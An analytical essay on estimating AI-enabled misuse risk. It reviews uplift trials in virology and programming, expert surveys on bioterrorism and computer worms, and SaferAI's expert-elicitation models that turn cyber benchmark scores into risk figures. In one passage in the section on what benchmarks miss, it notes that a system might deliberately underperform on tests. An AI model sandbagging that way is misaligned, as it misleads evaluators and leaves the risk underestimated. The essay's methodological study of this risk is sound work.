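The experts knew the trial's design and could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast. The machine-learning experts' professional knowledge gave them almost no advantage over the economists. The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Unlike the virologists, they judged the work itself reasonably well but were wrong about what AI would add.

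The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI helped less because the projects were large and complex and the programmers already knew them well. They expect that AI could still save time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) compares the results in its February update.

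| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

These figures probably understate the benefit of the newer tools. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The experts' forecasts, which were wrong about the tools in the first trial, might have been much closer for the tools of a year later.

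### Too low on benchmarks, too high on uplift

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave low probabilities to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. Superforecasters and biology experts surveyed in 2025 also underestimated how quickly models would improve on a virology test. In the laboratory and programming trials, however, forecasters overestimated the effect of AI. Parry and colleagues note the same contrast and ask whether the results of future trials will exceed forecasts, as benchmark results have.

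The two mistakes are compatible because the benchmark forecasts were about how fast models would improve, while the trial forecasts were about how much existing models would help people. Forecasters had to infer that help partly from test scores. The inference gap is the difference between what a test measures and the real-world ability that experts must infer from it.

If this gap explains the overestimates, uplift should be large when a trial resembles a benchmark and small when it does not. The two biology studies and the first programming trial fit that pattern. In the programming trial, models that did well on short, self-contained software tests slowed people down on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code.

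But the gap cannot explain why the virologists also overestimated the success rate of novices without AI by more than 20 percentage points. Research that Hong and colleagues cite found that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, so some of the overestimation may be ordinary optimism about whatever a trial is testing.

The gap probably has several causes, some of which would last longer than others. The usual explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation, since a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

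Bad advice from the models also seems to have been important. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. They found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

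A third possibility is that novices used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the novices with language models never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

Better models could fix bad advice fairly quickly, but a lack of practical skill would remain a barrier for longer. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis. If bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, both figures may be too low.

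Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models, so this remains a guess. METR (2026), a post by one of the laboratory trial's authors, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The post recommends a trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks that developers use between trials are still a good guide. Adding another model costs little once researchers have recruited the participants.

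So far, the claim that forecasters overestimate uplift is based on two trials, because the computer study had no published forecasts. The 77 people who forecast the laboratory trial were all checked against a single result, as were the 88 experts who forecast the programming trial. If each group's forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, both groups' would still be too high one time in four.

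Even a perfect forecast of the laboratory trial's result would not show what attackers could do. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It also gave novices only eight weeks to do the work and four hours of training in using language models, and a determined attacker could spend far longer on both.

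## Surveys of risk conditional on a capability

A trial can show whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but a government also needs to know how much that help would raise the risk of an epidemic. No experiment can measure this, so researchers ask experts and forecasters conditional questions. Respondents first estimate the chance of some harm in a given year. They then estimate it again assuming that a model has reached a stated test score or level of uplift, and once more with safeguards added.

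A virologist who knows little about AI can answer such questions without predicting when a model will reach the score, because testers can find that out. A developer can also collect the answers before a model reaches the score and decide which safeguards it would add. But respondents still have to judge what a score would mean outside the test, and most of their answers can't be checked.

### The 2025 biorisk survey

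The best-known survey of this kind is about biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. Twenty-seven of the experts claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some experts worked in leading university laboratories, while others came from think tanks or from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people already worried about the subject.

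Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then considered 13 hypothetical capabilities. The table gives the median expert's answers for two of these capabilities, and for one of the two with safeguards added.

| Assumption | Annual risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
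| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards and screening would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the laboratory capability added, or about nine-tenths.

The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is an overall forecast for 2028, so it includes any help respondents expected attackers to get from AI by then. Their estimate of the risk without AI could be lower.

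Oddly, a high test score raised the median more than a model that enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The difference is small and may be noise, or respondents may have taken the score as a sign of something broader. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that respondents had to imagine models achieving the test results in early 2026, and such models would probably have much better successors by 2028.

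The institute describes the generalists' results as similar to the experts'. However, Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of catastrophic biological events than biorisk experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. The two projects recruited people separately, so the later agreement does not show that either group changed its mind.

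### A threshold that models had already reached

Most respondents expected models to match the top virology team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams of virologists and found that it matched the best team by April 2025. On questions in their own specialities, individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% and o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The institute thinks models had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

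TIME covered the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline treats the answer to a hypothetical question as an estimate of the present risk. This is fair only if respondents would have kept their estimate of 1.5% after learning that the condition was true.

Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk with the capability at 1.5%, cannot logically give the capability more than a 20% chance of arriving, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Their low overall estimate depends on the capability being unlikely. Once it arrives, they must either raise their estimate to 1.5% or accept that the 1.5% was wrong.

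Respondents could have been wrong about the date and still right about the 1.5%, because predicting AI progress and judging what attackers could do with a capable model are different skills. But an error in one could have affected the other, because respondents who thought the score was more than five years away may have been picturing a model of the 2030s with many other abilities. Since o3 reached the score without those abilities, the score may mean less than they supposed. Active Site's laboratory trial supports this suspicion, as novices who could use o3 did no better at the core tasks. On the other hand, reaching the score early leaves more time for stronger models to appear before 2028.

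Nobody seems to have published a second survey of the same respondents. The closest evidence comes from Parry and colleagues, who, after o3 had reached the threshold, surveyed the 77 people who forecast the laboratory trial. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition of the harm was slightly broader. They may not have known about the virology result, or they may have trusted the safeguards developers had added since. They may also have thought a test score is weak evidence of what novices can do.

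Their other answers fit this last explanation. When they imagined a future trial in which half the participants completed the core tasks, their median rose to 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave for a model that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The laboratory tasks differ, but most of the 77 thought that success at one would correlate closely with success at the other.

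The two panels therefore roughly agreed on how much widespread laboratory ability would raise the risk. Inferring that ability from a test score looks much less reliable, which is a good reason to state the condition as a trial result instead.

### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), of the AI governance research nonprofit GovAI, uses a condition of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In his main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and a panel also rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He considers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people.

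Instead of asking for one overall probability, he breaks the risk into factors:

annual risk = number of people × share able to make the virus × share able to carry out the rest of the plan × share who would try that year × chance that a release causes an epidemic.

He does this for three groups and adds up the results. The arrows show which values change in the AI scenario.

| | Biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
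|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to carry out the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The chance that a release causes an epidemic is 20% throughout. Multiplying these central values gives an annual risk of 0.16% without the new capability and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulations, which draw each factor at random from a range, give 0.15% and 1.05%. (His tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but that reading would make the risk with AI about 2.7%.)

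In this breakdown, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk at first but only about a fifth in the AI scenario, because AI makes so many less qualified people capable. The AI scenario also assumes that twice as many people outside biology would try once success became easier, which a laboratory trial cannot test. Without this doubling, the risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7%.

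Righetti considers the evidence strongest for the number of people in each group and for how deadly an epidemic might be, which he bases on records of natural epidemics. He considers it weakest for how many people would try and for whether a release would spread. His 90% ranges are therefore wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the capability and from 0.15% to 13% with it. The bottom of the range with the capability equals his central estimate without it.

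Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. They estimated each factor, saw the overall estimate this implied, and could then give a different one if they distrusted it. Their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%, fairly close to Righetti's. But they had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Righetti describes sharing the draft as a trade-off between informing people and anchoring them.

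The reviewers were also less certain about harm than about laboratory skill. Their typical 90% range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

### GovAI's model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, apply a similar method to malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. They argue that the main obstacle is developing "elite exploits", exceptionally powerful ways to break into widely used software. In their AI scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could each develop one alone in three months of full-time work. They also assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards. Their comparison scenario assumes no further improvement in AI, which makes it a better baseline for isolating the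 effect of new capabilities than the biorisk survey's 0.3%.

One historical case is close to a test of this conditional question. In April 2017 a group leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, making them widely available. Within two months attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. However, this is only one leak, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. The better evidence about individuals comes from 1998 to 2005, when individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, until improved security made this much harder.

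Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering each round. In the AI scenario, the median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model gave a smaller increase, between $1 billion and $10 billion, partly because it counts only the first major attack in a year.

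Respondents mostly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about how willing states would be to launch worms and how capable mid-level hackers are. This disagreement makes their agreement on the overall risk less reassuring, because a high guess for one factor can cancel out a low guess for another.

The median respondent thought that the risk would be lower if a model were kept private behind safeguards, or if vetted defenders got access four months before a public release. But respondents differed widely on how much these measures would help, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

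As in the biorisk survey, respondents probably expected the capability too late. The median expert predicted it for 2031 and the median superforecaster for 2029. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts, which predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, "now appear conservative". They do not think the condition has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

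### A broader survey from MIT

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study, asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks still had a chance above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the category covering weapons and cyberattacks.

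These figures are hard to compare with those from the other surveys. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or less tangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The study also puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in one category. Its estimates are not conditional on a test score or level of uplift, so they cannot show how much a particular model would add to the risk.

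This vagueness leaves the overall risk very uncertain. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be only 10% if a single event would count under all 18 headings. The true overlap lies somewhere between these extremes, but it cannot be worked out from the individual figures.

The answer format may have raised the numbers too, because people dividing 100% among five levels may be reluctant to leave one empty. Even with the practical measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across groups. The study shows which broad areas experts worry about most, but a developer could not use it to decide what to do when a model reaches a certain score.

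### Anchors and medians

A respondent who has written down 0.3% may choose the next answer by adjusting that number rather than by thinking about the new situation. If respondents adjusted too little, as people often do, the fivefold increase in the biorisk survey is an underestimate. The starting number also matters, since examples of rare events can lower people's estimates of existential risk by orders of magnitude. The institute had published its 0.3% before it surveyed the 77 forecasters, so their identical median may not be independent confirmation.

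Organisers could test for anchoring by asking half the respondents only for the overall risk and the other half only for the risk given the capability. If the increase from the first group to the second differed much from the increase found when respondents answer both questions, the first question would be influencing answers to the second.

The 95% intervals in the institute's charts show how precisely the survey measured the experts' median answers, but not how much the experts disagreed. Among the 77 later forecasters, the middle half of the estimates covered a 200-fold range.

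Respondents disagree so much that a change in the median may match the change in very few individuals' estimates. The medians in this invented example match those in the biorisk survey.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5% | 0.3% | 1.38% |
| Risk with the capability | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 1.5% | 1.62% |

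The median rises fivefold although four of the five experts think the capability makes no difference. The mean rises by only 17%. Real answers are unlikely to be this extreme, but readers cannot rule this out from the two medians alone. Organisers should also publish how much each respondent's estimate changed.

Righetti reports that when experts and superforecasters were asked whether any known virus could cause an epidemic if someone released it, each group split into two camps. A median would have been misleading here, but a chart of every answer would have shown the split. Some respondents had misunderstood the question, so he gave their answers little weight. Bates argues more generally in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that a single summary figure misleads when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution.

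### Scoring without an outcome

The usual scoring rules cannot reward an honest answer about an epidemic that may never happen. The institute's 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring to address this problem. Under such a scheme, two teams of skilled forecasters would work separately, and the organisers would pay each team according to how closely it predicted the other's median. If each team expects the other to work hard and get near the truth, its best strategy is to try to forecast accurately too.

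Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to think carefully, but it rewards agreement rather than accuracy. A forecaster who has good evidence for 2% but expects the other team to say 0.3% will score best by saying 0.3%. A well-known published figure makes this worse because forecasters can expect each other to use it. Reciprocal scoring therefore works best when both teams have the same evidence, and it could lead a forecaster who knows more to withhold a warning.

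Researchers can also score the parts of a forecast that have outcomes, such as the date a model reaches the threshold or the result of an uplift trial. They have already found large errors this way. But they cannot use these checks to tell whether 1.5% is the right risk of an epidemic, and in the 2022 tournament participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

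### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such estimates make speculation look more solid than it is, which they call "pseudo-quantification". They accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long, but point out that governments still have to prioritise, and give alien invasion as an example of a risk that governments do not worry much about. They also object to forecasts of rare or unique events in general, unless the system involved is purely physical.

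Much of this applies to the biorisk survey. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying that the annual risk of an epidemic rises to 1.5% rather than 0.15% when an AI reaches a given virology score.

The objection is weaker against the parts of GovAI's models that come from data, such as the number of science graduates and the damage from past worms. The number of people who would attempt an attack is largely a guess, but the models list each factor separately, so a critic can replace the guess and recalculate the risk. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their results as order-of-magnitude guides, though they consider them better than intuition alone.

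In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are useful for policy and make forecasters accountable, because people can track who predicts AI progress accurately. She was a product manager at Metaculus, which has an interest in the matter. Her point about accountability is right for forecasts of when a capability will arrive, but much weaker for forecasts of the chance of an epidemic, because these produce almost no track record.

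A better reply is that governments have to judge the risk even if they refuse to put a number on it. Anyone who decides to release a model without safeguards is also assuming something about the risk, and others cannot challenge that assumption unless someone writes it down.

A large error in these estimates could change some decisions but not others. In the biorisk survey, safeguards and screening lowered the forecast annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, which means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 or more people. If the true reduction is a hundred times smaller, the figure is about nine. A cheap safeguard could be worth having in either case. For a measure that costs billions or delays medical research, the choice could depend on which figure is right, which a survey of this kind cannot determine.

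## Turning benchmark scores into risk estimates with expert panels

The biorisk survey asked people to estimate the annual risk of an epidemic directly from a test score. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to divide such estimates into smaller steps that specialists can judge more easily. Its first study, from March 2025, covered one stage of one kind of cyberattack. By December, SaferAI had models of nine complete attacks.

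### The Cybench workshop

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about a criminal group attacking a large American company. Participants considered only whether the group would manage to create and deploy malware, assuming the earlier stages of the attack had succeeded. They all started from a 25% chance of success without a language model, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

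The benchmark Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five tasks, with times ranging from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, they asked the experts to suppose it was the hardest a model could solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. An expert can picture such a model more easily than one that scores 40%, because a percentage doesn't show which tasks the model solved.

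The experts worked in two groups under the IDEA protocol. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read it and answer alone, five to discuss it within their group, and two and a half to give a final answer. Nine people attended, and seven answered throughout. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, so the results for the three hardest tasks come from five people. The table gives the averages of the final answers.

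| Fastest human time on the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The best Cybench score had reached 82% by the end of 2025, so within a year existing models were close to the level assumed in the higher estimate.

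### The inference gap

On the fourth task, the three experts in Group A gave final answers of 55%, 60% and 60%, and the two in Group B both gave 33%. Group A expected about four times as much uplift as Group B (33 percentage points against 8) from the same imaginary model. The panel's average of 48% fell between the two groups and matched no expert's answer. It also depended on which experts stayed to the end, since two from Group A and three from Group B would have averaged 43%.

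The question specified the model's score, but the groups disagreed about what the test measures. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. It also argued that few people know how to get good work out of a model.

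Before discussing the fourth task, Group A's members had answered 40%, 55% and 60%, and Group B's 32% and 35%. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 percentage points to 25. One member of Group B wrote on the last task that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about realism and less about difficulty. Some of the split may have existed from the start, since randomly dividing these five people into groups of three and two would put the two most sceptical in the pair one time in ten.

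Murray and colleagues see this split as an example of the inference gap. More precise scores would do little to close it. Group B's average rose by only 11 points from the easiest task to the hardest, while the two groups were 34 points apart at the hardest task. A government that knew a model's Cybench results exactly would still not know whether Group A or Group B was right, which matters more. The researchers therefore say that building more competition tasks won't help. They recommend uplift trials, sets of tests with different weaknesses, and research into why experts disagree about a test's validity.

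The workshop also had ordinary flaws. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. They asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals could take, and whether the model solved a task once or every time, and they seem to have assumed different answers. One member of Group A went from 45% on the second task to 40% on the third, explaining that the third was tedious rather than creative. That is a fair criticism of using solving time to measure difficulty, but the lower estimate conflicts with the logic of the question, since a model that can solve the third task should also be able to solve the second.

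### Six steps from a scenario to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend the approach from one stage of an attack to the whole of it. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack number about 560, and the researchers keep a few that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.
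2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline risk from incident records and case studies, and have a specialist review it.
4. Choose key risk indicators, measurable quantities such as benchmark scores that serve as indirect evidence about the factors.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if a model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
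6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range and multiplies the values together.

For attacks by people, the factors are

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The probability of success usually has several parts, one for each thing the attacker must achieve. Separating the factors lets experts distinguish the ways AI might help. A model could make each attempt more likely to succeed, make attempts cheaper and so more frequent, or attract people who would never have tried without its help.

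The method resolves some of the ambiguities that caused problems in the workshop. "Can solve" now means succeeding more than nine times in ten, and experts are told to consider a model's broader abilities instead of the particular skill in the task. Each answer has the IDEA protocol's four parts, including the expert's confidence that the true value falls within their range.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad baseline figures. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was attentive, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers would catch unintentional errors, which are likely to be subtler and which the reviewer may share.

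They prefer benchmarks to uplift trials as indicators because a trial is expensive and covers only the models it tested, while anyone can run a benchmark on the next model. The drawback is that experts can interpret the same benchmark result very differently, as the workshop had just shown.

### Why the counts matter so much

An invented example shows how uncertainty carries through when the factors are multiplied. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 20% succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. The experts are unsure about every factor, and the last column shows how much each one contributes to the uncertainty in the total, measured as its share of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

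| Factor | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 20 to 500 | 50% |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 3.3 to 30 | 23% |
| Probability of success | 20% | 13% to 30% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $170,000 to $1.5 million | 23% |

If the errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total runs from about $10 million to $970 million. Learning the exact probability of success would narrow this range only slightly, to between $11 million and $940 million. Learning the exact number of attackers would narrow it much more, to between $20 million and $500 million. An estimated probability of 20% can be at most five times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%, whereas an estimate of the number of attackers has no such limit.

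The average of the simulated totals is also far above $100 million, at about $260 million, because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. More than three-quarters of the totals are below this average. The "expected harm" from such a model therefore depends mostly on its worst outcomes.

Adding AI to the example would change several factors at once. If a model increased the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the probability of success by 50% each, the total would rise by a factor of 3.4, although no single expert answer would look alarming.

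### The nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks as indicators: Cybench, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find.

Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The risk model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty for each benchmark, so a complete set would have required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a reason, in two rounds. To save time, the researchers skipped any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time. The experts worked alone over a long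 period and met once online for a discussion led by superforecasters. For the other eight scenarios, language models playing security specialists estimated the uplift, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. As the tasks became harder, they disagreed more about quantities but about as much as before on probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that both findings may arise because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution about the quantity estimates, since security specialists spend their careers on whether an attack will work and much less time on how many people will decide to attempt one.

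The probabilities still matter. Across all nine models, the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk. One reason may be that the simulated experts, who supplied most of the estimates, disagreed less about quantities than people do. Another is that the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities of many steps, so errors can compound. If an attack has six steps, each with a 60% chance of success and a plausible range of 45% to 80%, the overall chance is 4.7%. The range around that figure is about 2% to 9% if errors in the steps are independent, but 0.8% to 26% if an expert is too pessimistic or too optimistic about every step.

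The panel also provides some evidence of how well experts recognise their own uncertainty. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The researchers measured the correlation between that distance and the width of the range for each expert. The values ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges at all. A low value doesn't prove overconfidence, since a lone dissenter can be right. One expert made a clear mistake, giving a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without having taken the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty, which could reflect carelessness or an extreme version of Group B's view.

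### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Systems that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it considerably further. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from attacks being more successful or more damaging. The models provided no clear evidence that AI would let ransomware groups move on from small companies to large ones.

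The "seven of nine" result comes mostly from simulated experts. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human panel expected much larger increases in total risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low in the other scenarios, the count could understate the problem.

The two exceptions, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-tier states, also look doubtful. In both, the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts' explanation was that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the averages were calculated. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and narrowing a skewed range lowers its average. In the invented example, the average was $260 million around a central estimate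 of $100 million. If an expert kept the $100 million but was certain of it to within a factor of three, the average would fall to $125 million. The estimated risk would roughly halve even if the expert didn't think attacks had become less likely or less harmful.

The espionage result fits poorly with a reported attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). A skilled attacker is unlikely to have given AI most of the work if the tools were a hindrance. However, the group may not belong to the top tier that SaferAI modelled, and one campaign doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

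Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but consider the results good enough for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. Comparing the risk with and without AI in one scenario is more reliable than using a dollar figure. If the baseline number of attackers is double the true figure, both totals double but their ratio stays the same. Comparing different scenarios is less reliable, because the benchmarks suit some scenarios far better than others. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase from current AI, yet neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

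### What benchmarks miss

Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda made the general case against relying on such tests in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025). Murray and colleagues cite them for the point that capability analyses often leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and exactly how harm occurs. Lukošiūtė and Swanda then took part in the Cybench workshop, and Swanda co-authored the nine cyber models.

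The SaferAI method partly addresses these concerns by estimating the number of attackers, the target and the damage separately, so a high benchmark score is no longer treated as a measure of risk by itself. But experts must still judge what the scores imply, which is what divided the workshop, and they must now do so for every factor. If they read too much into Cybench, they may overestimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the success rate, and these errors will multiply.

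A benchmark can also understate a system's capabilities. If testers fail to get the best out of the system, or it deliberately underperforms, every risk model that uses the score will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues say that the probability of such a failure, if modellers included it explicitly, would outweigh every other parameter in the model. Building more scenarios would not help, since they would all contain the same error.

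### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps is correct only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and half the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 30% of the time. The average pass rate is 60%, and 60% cubed is about 22%. In fact about 38% of attacks succeed, because most of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled.

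SaferAI deals with this by asking for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, which recovers most of the difference. In the example, the right answer is 75% for the second step and 84% for the third. An expert who forgets that the attacker has also passed the first step would answer 75% for the third, and the total would be 34% instead of 38%. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough, because failing at any step ends the attack. This holds as long as the experts understand "success at the previous step" to mean that the attacker has passed every step so far. If they sometimes forget this, small errors could add up over ten or more steps.

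The model does not correct for dependence between its main factors. More people will probably attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not measure this connection. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, an assumed link of this kind accounted for about a third of the risk in the AI scenario.

### Narrow questions and the total

Breaking a problem into parts helps only if the estimates for each part can be recombined correctly. Suppose two experts both expect an average criminal group to succeed four times a year. One pictures careful work, with 10 attempts a year and a 40% success rate, while the other pictures mass attacks, with 400 attempts and a 1% success rate. Averaging their answers to each question gives 205 attempts and a 20.5% success rate. Multiplying those averages gives about 42 successes a year, roughly ten times what either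 expert expects.

The simulation avoids this problem by picking one expert at random for each run and taking every factor from that person, so the two experts in the example would each contribute four successes. But a single expert can also be inconsistent, picturing careful work in one question and mass attacks in the next, especially when answering dozens of questions over several weeks. Murray and colleagues recognise this risk, and note that a broad question, such as whether a state would get into a network at all, lets people use what they know about outcomes without having to name every route.

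A simple check would be to show each expert the total their answers imply and ask whether they believe it. Righetti did this with the reviewers of his bioterrorism model. When an expert rejects the total, either their intuition or one of their answers must be wrong, and it would be useful to find out which. Agreement on the total is weaker evidence because errors in different factors can cancel out, as GovAI's study of computer worms showed.

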